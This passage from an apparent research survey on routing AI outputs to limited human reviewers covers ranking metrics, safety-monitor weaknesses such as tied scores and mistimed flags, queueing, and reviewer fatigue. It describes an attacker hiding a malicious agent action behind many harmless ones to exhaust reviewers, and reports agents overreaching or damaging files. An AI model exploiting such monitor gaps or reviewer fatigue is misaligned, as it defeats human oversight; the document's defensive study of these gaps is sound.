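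The same thing can happen when several classifiers send flags to one team. Suppose a guard scores a group of chat replies at 40%, and 5% of them are harmful. A monitor scores a group of transcripts at 20%, and 20% of them are harmful. Even if each classifier ranks its own outputs perfectly, merging the two lists by raw score will put the chat replies ahead of transcripts that are four times as likely to be harmful.

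An operator also needs accurate probabilities to work out λ, and to know when to stop reviewing on a quiet day.

### Measures that fit a fixed capacity

Recall within capacity is the number of harmful outputs among the top K divided by the total number of harmful outputs. Precision within capacity is the same count divided by K. Both divisors are the same for every classifier scored on the same data, so the two measures always rank classifiers in the same order.

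Gulati and Wunder show that the harm left among unread outputs follows from the same count. If π is the base rate, b is the share of outputs that people review and R is recall within capacity, then

share of unread outputs that are harmful = π(1 − R)/(1 − b).

If 0.1% of a million outputs are harmful and reviewers read 2,000 outputs with a recall of 60%, they miss 400 harmful outputs, which leaves a remaining risk of about 0.04%. When the base rate and the number of reviews are fixed, this risk depends only on recall, so a paper that reports both is giving the same evidence twice.

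Gulati and Wunder also prove that AUC is almost the same as recall averaged over every possible review capacity:

average recall = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC.

In the running example, that average covers every capacity from zero to a million reviews a day, and only 0.2% of that range is at or below 2,000.

This can make the wrong classifier score higher on AUC. For example, two invented classifiers, C and D, score the running example's million outputs. C scores half of the harmful outputs above all other outputs and doesn't distinguish the other half from harmless ones. D spreads the harmful outputs evenly among the top-scoring 10% of harmless ones.

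| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Recall at a 10% false-positive rate | 55% | 100% |
| Average recall at false-positive rates up to 0.2% | 50% | 1% |
| Harmful outputs caught in 2,000 reviews | about 500 | about 20 |

D has a much higher AUC, but C catches 25 times as many harmful outputs. Their curves of recall against false-positive rate cross at about 5.3%, so D is the better choice only for a team that can read more than about 53,000 outputs a day. D also has higher recall at a 10% false-positive rate, because 10% is above the crossing point.

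The third row is a partial AUC, which averages recall over a limited range of false-positive rates. A limit of 0.2% suits this team because it allows about 2,000 false alarms. Partial AUC is useful when capacity varies from day to day, but counting the catches among the top K is simpler and more direct if capacity is fixed.

### The running example with 2,000 reviews a day

With unlimited reviewers, classifier B was much better than A, costing 15,895 a day against 41,100. A limit of 2,000 reviews can make A the better choice.

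The team can read all of A's roughly 1,100 flags within the limit, and 600 of them are harmful outputs. B raises 5,895 flags, of which 900 are harmful. If the team reads B's flags in random order, it reads about a third of them and catches about 305 harmful outputs. Reading them in order of arrival gives the same result, unless harmful outputs tend to arrive at particular times. To catch 600 this way, the team would need to review about 3,930 of B's flags a day.

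B does better if the team first reads the outputs B scores highest. How much better depends on how well B ranks the outputs it flags, which its recall and false-positive rate at one threshold don't measure. The table below assumes r = 1, h = 100 and e = 1, as before.

| What the team reads | Reviews | Harmful outputs caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A's flags | 1,100 | 600 | 41,100 |
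| B's flags in random order | 2,000 | 305 | 71,500 |
| A's flags, then B's other flags in random order | 2,000 | 656 | 36,400 |
| B's flags in the best possible order | 2,000 | 900 | 12,000 |

The third row applies if A and B are the same model at two thresholds. A's flags are the 1,100 highest-scoring outputs on B's list, so the team can review those and fill its 900 spare slots from the rest of the list. This catches 56 more harmful outputs, even if the team doesn't know how the rest are ranked.

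If A and B are different models, B is better only if the 2,000 outputs it scores highest include more harmful ones than A's top 2,000. Comparing B's top 2,000 with only the 1,100 outputs A flags would be unfair, since reviewers could use the 900 spare slots to read the outputs A scores just below its threshold. To compare the models, the operator has to sort a labelled sample by each model's scores and count the harmful outputs at the top of each list. Accuracy and the number of flags at a default threshold don't provide this count.

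### Tied scores and mistimed flags

Ranking outputs works only if their scores differ. The benchmark from Pramod and colleagues shows how often language-model monitors give different transcripts the same score. If more than 10% of harmless transcripts get a monitor's top score, the monitor has no usable threshold, because the only one that meets the benchmark's 10% limit on false positives flags nothing.

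One of their monitors reads the whole conversation and rates how malicious its tasks are. With Google's Gemma 4 model, it had a recall of 96% on decomposition attacks, but its lowest achievable false-positive rate on prompt injections was 63%. Every transcript in the prompt-injection test contains the injected instruction, which the agent ignores in the harmless ones, and the monitor gave high scores whether or not the agent followed it. When the researchers asked for a rating of the agent's latest action instead, recall on injections was 99.7%.

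Claude Haiku 4.5 had a milder form of the problem on a quarter of the decomposition transcripts. Its AUC was 0.945, close to Gemma's 0.961, but its recall was 55%, against 98% for Gemma. Haiku gave a single whole-number rating from 1 to 10, while Gemma's score was the average of five ratings. A threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of harmless transcripts, which was over the limit, and a threshold of 10 flagged none, so most of the allowance for false alarms went unused. Single ratings don't always cause this, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single ratings and reached 97% recall.

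A team with a fixed number of review slots can fill them all by reading every output scored 10 and then choosing at random among the 9s. Gulati and Wunder break ties this way, as does *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which compares ways of selecting 1% to 20% of 26,710 automated judgements for review. But random choice adds no information, so within a tied group, recall rises in a straight line with the number of reviews. For the monitor whose false-alarm rate could not go below 63%, a team that could tolerate false alarms on 10% of harmless transcripts would read about a sixth of the tied group, and its recall could not exceed 16%.

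Ties are a bigger problem at realistic review capacities. Pramod and colleagues report that most of their monitors had a usable threshold at the 10% limit. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor design and attack type had no usable threshold with Gemma. A team that reads 2,000 of a million outputs has an even lower limit, 0.2%.

They also suggest reporting how many different scores a monitor gives, as an easy check. In one faulty run, the Qwen3.6 model used up its allowed output on reasoning before it reached a score, so the program filled in the lowest possible score. The number of different scores dropped from 303 to 10, and AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500.

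The results are even lower when the timing of flags counts. The monitor with 96% recall on decomposition attacks placed its first flag between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal in only 17% of cases. The best monitor did so in 50%. Almost all the lost credit came from flagging too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

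An early flag can waste a review slot if the reviewer reads the transcript immediately, because there may be nothing wrong in it yet. If the review happens after the run has finished, the reviewer can read on to the harmful part, so the benchmark's penalty for early flags seems too harsh for that kind of review.

Refusals also take up review slots when monitors flag them. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts and changed the copies so that the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that rate the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies.

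### Two scores with the same review budget

Gulati and Wunder tested how much a better ranking helps when review capacity is fixed. They studied wrong answers to maths problems, which are much easier to label than harmful outputs. Three open models answered problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from the harder MATH set. Each model then judged its own answers.

The researchers took two confidence scores from this judging step. The first was the probability the model gave to "yes" when judging whether an answer was correct. The second came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations while it judged. They then sent the 5% of answers with the lowest confidence to review. The last column shows the largest share of errors that any score could catch when 5% of answers are reviewed, calculated from the error rates.

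| Model and problems | AUC, probe | AUC, self-judgement | Errors caught, probe | Errors caught, self-judgement | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.879 | 0.848 | 48.7% | 26.3% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.873 | 40.2% | 30.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.813 | 0.697 | 22.7% | 12.0% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.914 | 0.822 | 25.4% | 20.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.888 | 0.848 | 17.0% | 15.7% | 19% |
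| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.865 | 0.696 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 10% |

The probe caught more errors in all six cases. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, it caught nearly a third more than the model's self-judgement. Someone choosing by AUC would have had no reason to pick the probe there, since self-judgement had a slightly higher AUC, though the gap was within the range of chance.

The probe's 10.1% recall for Llama on MATH is arguably its best result, although it looks like its worst. Nearly half of Llama's answers were wrong, so reviewing 5% of all its answers could catch at most about a tenth of the errors. Almost every answer the probe selected was wrong, compared with about four in five of those selected by self-judgement. Recall within capacity is hard to interpret without this upper limit.

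The probe's advantage shrank as review capacity grew. When reviewers could read 10% of outputs, the difference was clearly larger than chance in only four of the six cases. At 20%, it was no longer clear for Gemma or Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. A comparison at one capacity therefore doesn't show which score is better at another.

The probe also did badly on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers trained it on one problem set and tested it on the other, its AUC fell in all six cases, and self-judgement beat it in five. The models' numerical precision and the answer length limit changed along with the problems, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Between 6% and 49% of the answers in these tests were wrong, but harmful outputs may be thousands of times rarer. A safety team would then have far fewer positive examples for training a probe and checking that it still worked.

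### Outputs that arrive in a stream

So far, the team has had a whole day's outputs to sort. In practice they arrive continuously, and a harmful one may do more damage while it waits. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling the flow of AI output into human review, uses the standard equation for a backlog:

next backlog = max(0, current backlog + new work − capacity).

By Little's law, the expected wait is the backlog divided by the number of reviews completed per day. If all 5,895 of classifier B's daily flags join a queue and the team reads 2,000, the backlog grows by 3,895 a day. After ten days, a new flag would wait more than 19 days for review.

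Delays become long even before the work exceeds the reviewers' capacity. Makhijani and colleagues simulated Facebook's review queues to test moving one queue to a different review centre. The move raised the share of reviewers' time spent on reviews from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait for a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. Work arrives in bursts, and a team with almost no spare time takes a long time to clear each burst. An operator who needs quick reviews should therefore set K somewhat below the number of outputs the team could read if it never paused.

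*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) criticises the fixed thresholds that social media platforms use, because the numbers of posts and reviewers vary over the day. It proposes an algorithm whose threshold rises and falls with the queue. The algorithm estimates the loss that reviewing a post would avoid, and admits the post for review if a weighted version of that loss is larger than the number of similar posts already waiting. That number measures the delay that admitting the post would cause for others.

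The length of the queue thus replaces λ, and the operator doesn't have to forecast traffic. Suppose each waiting output adds 0.01 to the price of a review. With the running example's costs, the threshold is 4% when 300 outputs are waiting and 10% when 900 are. Lykouris and Weng prove that their algorithm's average excess loss grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays in circulation, whereas relying only on AI or sending everything to people makes the loss grow in proportion to that time.

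The damage from a harmful post depends on how many people see it before a reviewer removes it. LinkedIn has ranked posts for review by the probability of a violation. Meta has multiplied that probability by recent views, and Makhijani and colleagues considered multiplying it by predicted future views. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that all three rankings can waste reviews because they ignore what the platform will learn by waiting.

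In their example, a team can review one post per period, and one text post and one video arrive each period. An unread text post causes a loss of 2 per period for five periods. An unread video causes a loss of 3 in its first period. After that, it is equally likely to cause no further loss or a loss of 6 in each of the next four periods. The video has the higher current loss, 3 against 2, and the higher expected total loss, 15 against 10. A team that chooses by either measure always reviews the new video, so the text posts go unread and the average loss is 10 per period.

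The team does better to leave each video for one period and review it only if it takes off. Each video then causes a loss of 3, but in half of the periods no video needs a review, so the team can read a new text post instead. The average loss falls to 3 + 5 = 8.

Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Each post's priority is its loss in the current period plus its expected future loss. They calculate the future loss by assuming the team can still review the post later at a penalty of γ. This γ is again the Lagrange multiplier, now for a queue, and it depends on how fast posts arrive and how fast people review them. A simpler version multiplies the probability of a violation by the sum of recent views and predicted future views, capped at γ.

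The simpler version was tested on the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, with capacity to review 1% to 20% of the queue. It reduced views of violating videos by at least 3.6% compared with the existing rules. It needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews to match the results of the two rules based on views. The violation probabilities were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so violations were far more common than serious harm is in AI outputs.

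The comparison with AI outputs is also imperfect. A chat reply usually reaches one person immediately, so a short delay in reviewing it may change little. An agent that is still running is more like a spreading video. It may do more damage while its transcript waits for review, but its next few actions may also show that the flag was a false alarm.

A classifier's mistakes delay the review of other outputs as well as the ones it gets wrong. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies this with real online comments in a simulated review queue. The simulation treated delays as more harmful for toxic comments, which also took longer to review, especially if they were about certain groups. The scheduler received only the classifier's prediction of whether each comment was toxic.

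Lee and colleagues use the classifier's known error rates to calculate the mix of toxic and harmless comments under each predicted label, then weight the penalty for delay accordingly. This closed about 30% of the gap between a simple scheduler that treats each predicted label as true and one given the true labels.

They then compared 500 versions of one classifier. Among versions with 80% to 85% accuracy, the cost of delay varied by as much as 15% to 20%, and some of the less accurate versions had lower costs. Lee and colleagues derive a formula for this cost that needs only the classifier's error rates, the costs of delay, and the rates at which comments arrive and people review them. In tests on three thresholds and three classifiers, the formula ranked them in the same order as full simulations of the queue. An operator could use the formula to choose between finished classifiers without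 training a new one for each review capacity.

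## How do reviewers' limits change which outputs should reach them?

So far, we have assumed that e, the share of harmful outputs that reviewers catch, is the same for every output and reviewer. In practice, reviewers miss some kinds of harm more often than others, differ in skill, and may get careless after hours of reading. So reviewing the riskiest outputs is not always the best use of their time.

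### Review value

If eᵢ is the chance that a review of output i prevents the harm, the output's review value becomes

vᵢ = pᵢ × hᵢ × eᵢ,

and the operator has to set this against the cost of the review, rᵢ. A team with too few reviewers still ranks outputs by vᵢ/rᵢ, but differences in eᵢ can now change the order.

Suppose a reviewer has time to read only one of two transcripts. In one, an agent has finished its run and may have leaked a password. In the other, an agent has proposed a code change that may contain a back door, but nobody has added the change to the product yet.

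| | Finished run | Proposed code |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 40% | 10% |
| Severity | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a review prevents the harm | 10% | 80% |
| Review value | 4 | 8 |
| Cost of review | 1 | 1 |

The finished run is four times as likely to be harmful, but the reviewer should read the proposed code instead. If the password leaked, someone has probably used it already, so reading the transcript prevents little. A better classifier wouldn't change this choice, because both probabilities are already correct. If the chance of preventing the leak's harm were only 2%, the finished run wouldn't be worth a review even with unlimited reviewers, though the operator could still change the password automatically.

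For AI outputs, eᵢ depends on whether the action has already taken effect, whether the transcript contains enough evidence to judge it, and whether the reviewer has the right expertise. A classifier trained only to predict harm doesn't estimate any of these.

### An experiment with errors that can be fixed

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of ranking on wrong answers instead of harmful outputs. They generated 720 answers from 120 facts in two public datasets, TAT-QA (questions about financial tables and text) and SciFact (scientific claims with evidence). Half of the answers were wrong, and the other half were correct and matched them in style. The review budget was 20%, or 144 answers.

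Each wrong answer had one of five kinds of error. The researchers gave each kind a severity and a repair value, which corresponds to eᵢ. The repair value is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for how clearly the evidence shows what is wrong and one for how clearly it determines the correction. An incorrect number scores 1 on both because the correct number is in the table. A claim that overstates its scope scores 0.3 on both, so its repair value is 0.09.

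The outcome measure, which doesn't use these values directly, counts an error as repaired if the answer containing it is among the 144 reviewed and a fixed rule can correct it from the source data. The last two columns below show the results of one run in which the researchers ranked answers by review value.

| Kind of error | Repair value | Severity | Share reviewed | Fixable by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
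| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 93% | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 22% | 32 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 38% | 0 of 120 |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0% | 0 of 60 |

The main results are averages over 32 runs:

| Ranking | Errors left unread | Errors left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| By risk | 60.5% | 88.1% |
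| By review value | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

With 144 reviews for 360 errors, at least 60% of the errors must go unread, and both rankings came very close to that limit. Their recall was therefore nearly the same, but ranking by risk led to about 43 repairs and ranking by review value to about 102.

To check that the improvement didn't come from better detection, Park and colleagues also took a stronger verifier's risk scores and changed only how the queue used them. Every version of the queue left 60.0% of the errors unread. Ranking by risk alone left 76.7% of the errors unrepaired, and multiplying risk by repair value cut this to 60.0%, the lowest possible. Multiplying by severity as well raised it to 66.7%, because this prioritized serious errors that the rules couldn't fix. The pattern was similar on 200 answers whose risk scores came from a language model, with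 75.0% unrepaired for risk alone, 64.0% with repair value and 72.0% with severity as well.

Ranking by review value did worse on one measure, the severity-weighted share of error left unread, which rose from 54.9% to 66.8% because the most serious errors had low repair values. This trade-off is right if reviewers can't fix those errors, but not if the assumed repair values are wrong.

Much of the result follows from the set-up. The kind of error determines the repair value and largely determines whether a rule can fix it, so a ranking that favours wrong numbers will naturally do well on a measure that rewards fixing them. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added 0.2 to both parts of the repair values (88.8% unrepaired, against 88.1% for risk), but with random changes of up to 0.3 in either direction, ranking by review value still did better in 84.3% of trials. Rewording the answers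 to remove telltale phrases cut the gap from 16.5 percentage points to 7.7, mainly because ranking by risk improved. The errors were also artificial, and no human reviewer took part.

Safety reviewers can also block a dangerous reply or stop an agent without working out what it should have done. This is easier than repair, and the experiment gives no credit for it. For harms that haven't happened yet, eᵢ may therefore vary less than the repair values do. But the experiment also shows a risk of ranking this way, because the queue never reached an overstated scope. If a safety team assigned some category of harm a very low eᵢ, reviewers might never read an example of it, and nobody would find out if the estimate was wrong.

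### Flags that people may ignore

A flag doesn't always lead to a review. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies services in which an algorithm only prompts people to act, such as a hospital that alerts staff to patients at risk. Some people ignore the prompt, and others ask for the service without one. The service has a limited number of places, which are allocated at random if too many people ask.

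In their example, 100 people could benefit from a service with 20 places. Each person has a 60% chance of asking for a place if the algorithm flags them and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The benefits of serving different people are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly. The last column follows from these figures.

| Share flagged | Expected requests | Average benefit per request | Total benefit |
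|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 0.65 | 9.75 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% leaves five places empty, which Chan and colleagues call underutilisation. Flagging 20% fills every place, but 8 of the 20 requests come from people the algorithm didn't flag, whose average benefit is only 0.4. Flagging a few more people makes it more likely that a place goes to someone with a high score. Past 30%, the extra people have lower scores and start to crowd out better candidates, which the researchers call cannibalisation.

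They prove that, in a large system, the best share to flag is the larger of the share that just fills the places and the share that gives the highest average benefit per request. In the example these are 20% and about 30%, so the service should flag about 30%. With 40 places, it should flag 60%, the share needed to fill them. If nobody asks without a flag, the best policy is to fill the places with the highest scorers, which is the top-K rule.

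The same reasoning applies to the choice between classifiers, since AUC includes thresholds that the service would never use. Operational AUC takes each capacity that the service expects to have, finds the share of true cases that get a place at the best threshold, and averages the results. Let ρ be the number of places divided by the number of people, f the share flagged and R the recall. Let p₀ be the chance that someone asks without a flag and Δ the increase from a flag. When every place is full, the share of true cases served is

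ρ × (p₀ + ΔR) / (p₀ + Δf).

The numerator is the share of true cases who ask, and the denominator is the share of all people who ask. ρ divided by the denominator is the chance that a request gets a place.

Chan and colleagues tested this in a simulation of care for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients a shift and can check only some of them. The researchers compared a commercial model from Epic (AUC 0.826) with their own model (AUC 0.806). When the assistant could check 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model led to timely checks on 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and 22.8% more at best, despite its lower AUC. Operational AUC ranked the two correctly, with 0.39 for the researchers' model and 0.34 for Epic's. The comparison depends on estimates,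 made with a clinician, that 10% of unflagged patients and 60% of flagged patients get checked.

Several features of this model carry over to AI review. Review capacity is limited, and a person who receives an alert may not act on it. User reports, staff tips and random audits take up reviewers' time, much like requests from unflagged people in the model. However, users presumably report harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, whereas in the basic model everyone is equally likely to ask. In an extension of the model, the best threshold is stricter when the people who ask unprompted tend to be those who benefit most.

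Random allocation is the assumption least likely to hold. An AI company has a score for every flagged output, so it can sort the queue and have reviewers see the highest-scoring outputs first. With random allocation, the best policy always flags some minimum share of people, however few places there are, so recall at stricter thresholds is irrelevant. But when the queue is sorted and there are very few reviewers, recall at the strictest thresholds is almost all that matters. Operational AUC in its published form would therefore evaluate a safety classifier at the wrong thresholds, unless reviewers pick flags at random or in order of arrival.

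Chan and colleagues also simulated services that give some or all places to the highest scorers. Their threshold rule stayed close to the best one over a wide range of cases. The exception in the sepsis simulation was when capacity was very low, as it normally is in AI review.

### Matching outputs to reviewers

Reviewers also differ. In research on learning to defer, a system learns which cases to leave to a model and which to pass to a person, depending on who is more likely to be right. Many of these methods ignore workload, so if one expert is better than everyone else at everything, they send that expert every case.

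Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add a limit for each person. Their system, DeCCaF, first trains a classifier to predict the right answer. It then trains another model to predict qᵢⱼ, the chance that decision-maker j is right about case i. Finally, a solver chooses the assignments that maximise

Σ qᵢⱼxᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if case i goes to j and 0 otherwise. Every case goes to one decision-maker, and nobody gets more cases than they can handle. The prediction model needs only one person's past decision on each case, which is what most companies have.

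Assigning all the cases together can be much better than giving each one, as it arrives, to the best available reviewer. Suppose a security specialist and a generalist can each read one more output. The specialist would judge an odd chat reply correctly 90% of the time and a suspicious piece of code 85% of the time. The generalist's figures are 80% and 30%. If the reply arrives first and goes to the specialist, the generalist gets the code, and the team can expect 1.2 correct judgements. Swapping the two assignments raises this to 1.65.

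DeCCaF is a predict-then-optimise method. It trains its models to estimate probabilities, with extra weight on more serious mistakes, and applies the workload limits only when it assigns cases. The company can therefore change the limits every day without retraining the models.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on alerts about fraudulent bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts. On average, it cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% compared with other methods, and it was clearly better in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a false alarm, it did no better than assigning cases at random. At that ratio, the model that predicted which analysts would be right ranked them worse than chance. Of the three ratios tested, that one is the closest to the running example's ratio of 100.

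The researchers also point out that a system like this could give the best analyst all the hardest cases, which would make that analyst's record look worse. They suggest also giving everyone some random cases, so the company can compare analysts fairly and notice when their performance changes.

### Disagreement among reviewers

Estimating whether a reviewer will be right assumes that there is a right answer. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. The actions were mostly hard cases and the personas were written to differ in their tolerance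 for risk, so the result is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

People can agree closely on more factual questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labelled 120 software tools by the kind of data each handles and whether its effects reach beyond the user, with a kappa of 0.89. People can agree much more easily on whether a tool can delete files than on whether an agent should have deleted one, so a company might get more consistent reviews by asking reviewers the factual question and applying a written policy to the answer.

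Another response to disagreement is to have two people read the same output. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024), which is about volunteer moderators on Reddit, treats agreement as a goal because a decision that several moderators support is more likely to fit the community's rules. But a second reading uses time that could go to an unread output. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of harmful outputs and their mistakes are independent. A second reading then catches another 21%, while a first reading of a new output catches 70%. If the harms are equally severe, the second reading is worthwhile only when the output is more than about three times as likely to be harmful as any unread one. Real reviewers often miss the same things, which makes second readings even less useful.

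### Reviewers who get tired

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy depends on how many cases they have already handled. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve, for example from 90% to 100% and then towards 70%. The paper's system, FALCON, assigns each new case to the reviewer or a classifier based on the case itself and the reviewer's workload so far. It learns by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible while keeping the reviewer's total workload within set limits.

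The table shows accuracy on a set of ordinary photographs, averaged over every possible division of work between the classifier and the person. None of the methods had trained on these particular fatigue patterns.

| Fatigue | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Normal | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Rapid | 71.7% | 67.5% |

FALCON's lead is larger when fatigue matters more. But it leads by more than two points even when the reviewer hardly tires, so some of the advantage probably comes from other parts of its design. All the reviewers in these tests were simulated.

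Zhang and colleagues compare their curves with a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. In the running example, a fall of that size would raise the review threshold only from about 1.3% to 1.5%. If the fall affected every kind of harm equally, it wouldn't change the ranking of outputs. But reviewers would catch about 15% fewer of the harmful outputs they read late in the session, which is a good reason to put the outputs with the highest review value near the start.

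Turan assumes much faster fatigue. In the simulation, an agent asks a person to approve its riskier actions, and the operator chooses how many actions count as risky. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C actions. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with every action reviewed, until it reaches 20%.

| Actions before fatigue (C) | Danger let through if everything goes to review | Danger let through at the best rate | Best share to review |
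|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% | 64% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% | 72% |

In every row, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer lets more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them. Turan says this follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. With C at 25, the reviewer misses four out of five dangerous actions after 65 reviews. The mix of actions is also unusual, since Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking.

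The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the actions. If the highest-scoring actions came first, a lower threshold would only add actions to the end of the list. The extra reviews couldn't tire the reviewer before the higher-scoring ones, and each would still have at least a 20% chance of catching something. Under the same fatigue curve, reviewing more actions could therefore never let more danger through. A team that reads finished transcripts can sort actions this way, but an approval system can't, because the agent is waiting for an answer before it continues.

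When the operator can't control the order, an attacker might exploit fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of the harmless actions to a reviewer with C at 25, 50 harmless actions are enough for the malicious one to get through 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. These figures come from the same assumed curve.

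### Evidence from real reviewers

People can be unreliable even before they get tired. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent that carried out 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action separately let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Some of those actions may have seemed harmless or even helpful, so this isn't an error rate for serious harms. Still, it is far above the zero error rate that Turan's model assumes reviewers start with.

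The study also gives some reason to doubt that fewer prompts make people more careful. Another group first wrote general rules, such as always asking before the agent spends money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unrequested actions that went through was 20 percentage points higher. Of the 148 that went through, 133 did so because a participant approved them when asked. The two groups' systems also differed in other ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the higher share.

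Evidence on whether quality falls over time is mixed. The radiologists' recall declined, but *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that online crowd workers' quality stayed consistent for as long as they worked on a task. Crowd workers can stop when they feel tired or bored, but employees on a shift often can't. Staff who review AI transcripts are probably closer to the radiologists in this respect, although their work is more varied.

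Security analysts, like AI reviewers, search large numbers of alerts for rare attacks. At one large site, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false alarms. These figures show overload, but they don't measure how much an analyst's judgement worsens during a shift. For that, the first paper, a survey of alert screening, relies on analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which tests ways of presenting alerts, uses simulated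 analysts.

Software practitioners who use AI agents, interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), said that they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to approve each action, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A model of gradual fatigue leaves out both problems. Automatic approval reduces e to zero at once, and a prompt that hides an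 action's effects keeps e low even when the user is alert.

The number of outputs can also be a poor measure of workload. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites earlier research finding that commercial content moderators often prefer a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones because the mild ones take more thought and time. If the same is true of AI outputs, borderline cases take more effort to review and are less likely to be harmful, and both are reasons to rank them lower in the queue.

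In June 2026, Turan knew of no fatigue curve measured on people who review agents' actions. A company could measure one by mixing known errors into the normal queue and recording how many its reviewers catch at different points in a shift. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting errors like this and rotating reviewers before their attention fades. They warn that long-term use of AI systems can erode the skills reviewers need, and a test that covers a single shift wouldn't detect that.

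## Must the classifier be retrained, or is a better threshold enough?

A company that already has a safety classifier can improve its review decisions without retraining it. Retraining requires more labelled outputs, computing time and a new round of tests, so it is worth doing only if it achieves something that simpler changes, such as a new threshold, can't.

### Five changes an operator can make

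The table lists the options from the smallest change to the largest.

| Change | What it does | Needs retraining | Changes the order of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Sends more or fewer outputs to review | No | No |
| Recalibrate | Turns scores into accurate probabilities | No | Only when several classifiers or sizes of harm share a queue |
| Re-rank by review value | Multiplies each probability by severity and the chance that a review helps | No | Yes |
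| Reweight the training loss | Makes costly mistakes count for more in training | Yes | Yes |
| Train on a decision loss | Trains for the cost of the final review decisions | Yes | Yes |

Re-ranking alone can help a lot, as Park and colleagues found when they kept the risk scores fixed and changed only how the queue used them. But if a classifier gives a harmful output and a harmless one the same score, no threshold or rescaling will separate them.

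Suppose a very small classifier can use only one of two yes-or-no features of each output. In the running example, 1,000 of the million daily outputs are harmful.

| Feature | Outputs that have it | Harmful outputs among them | Total log loss | Harmful outputs caught in 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involves computer code | 500,000 | 970 | 7,348 | about 4 |
| Opens a file of passwords | 2,000 | 150 | 7,390 | 150 |

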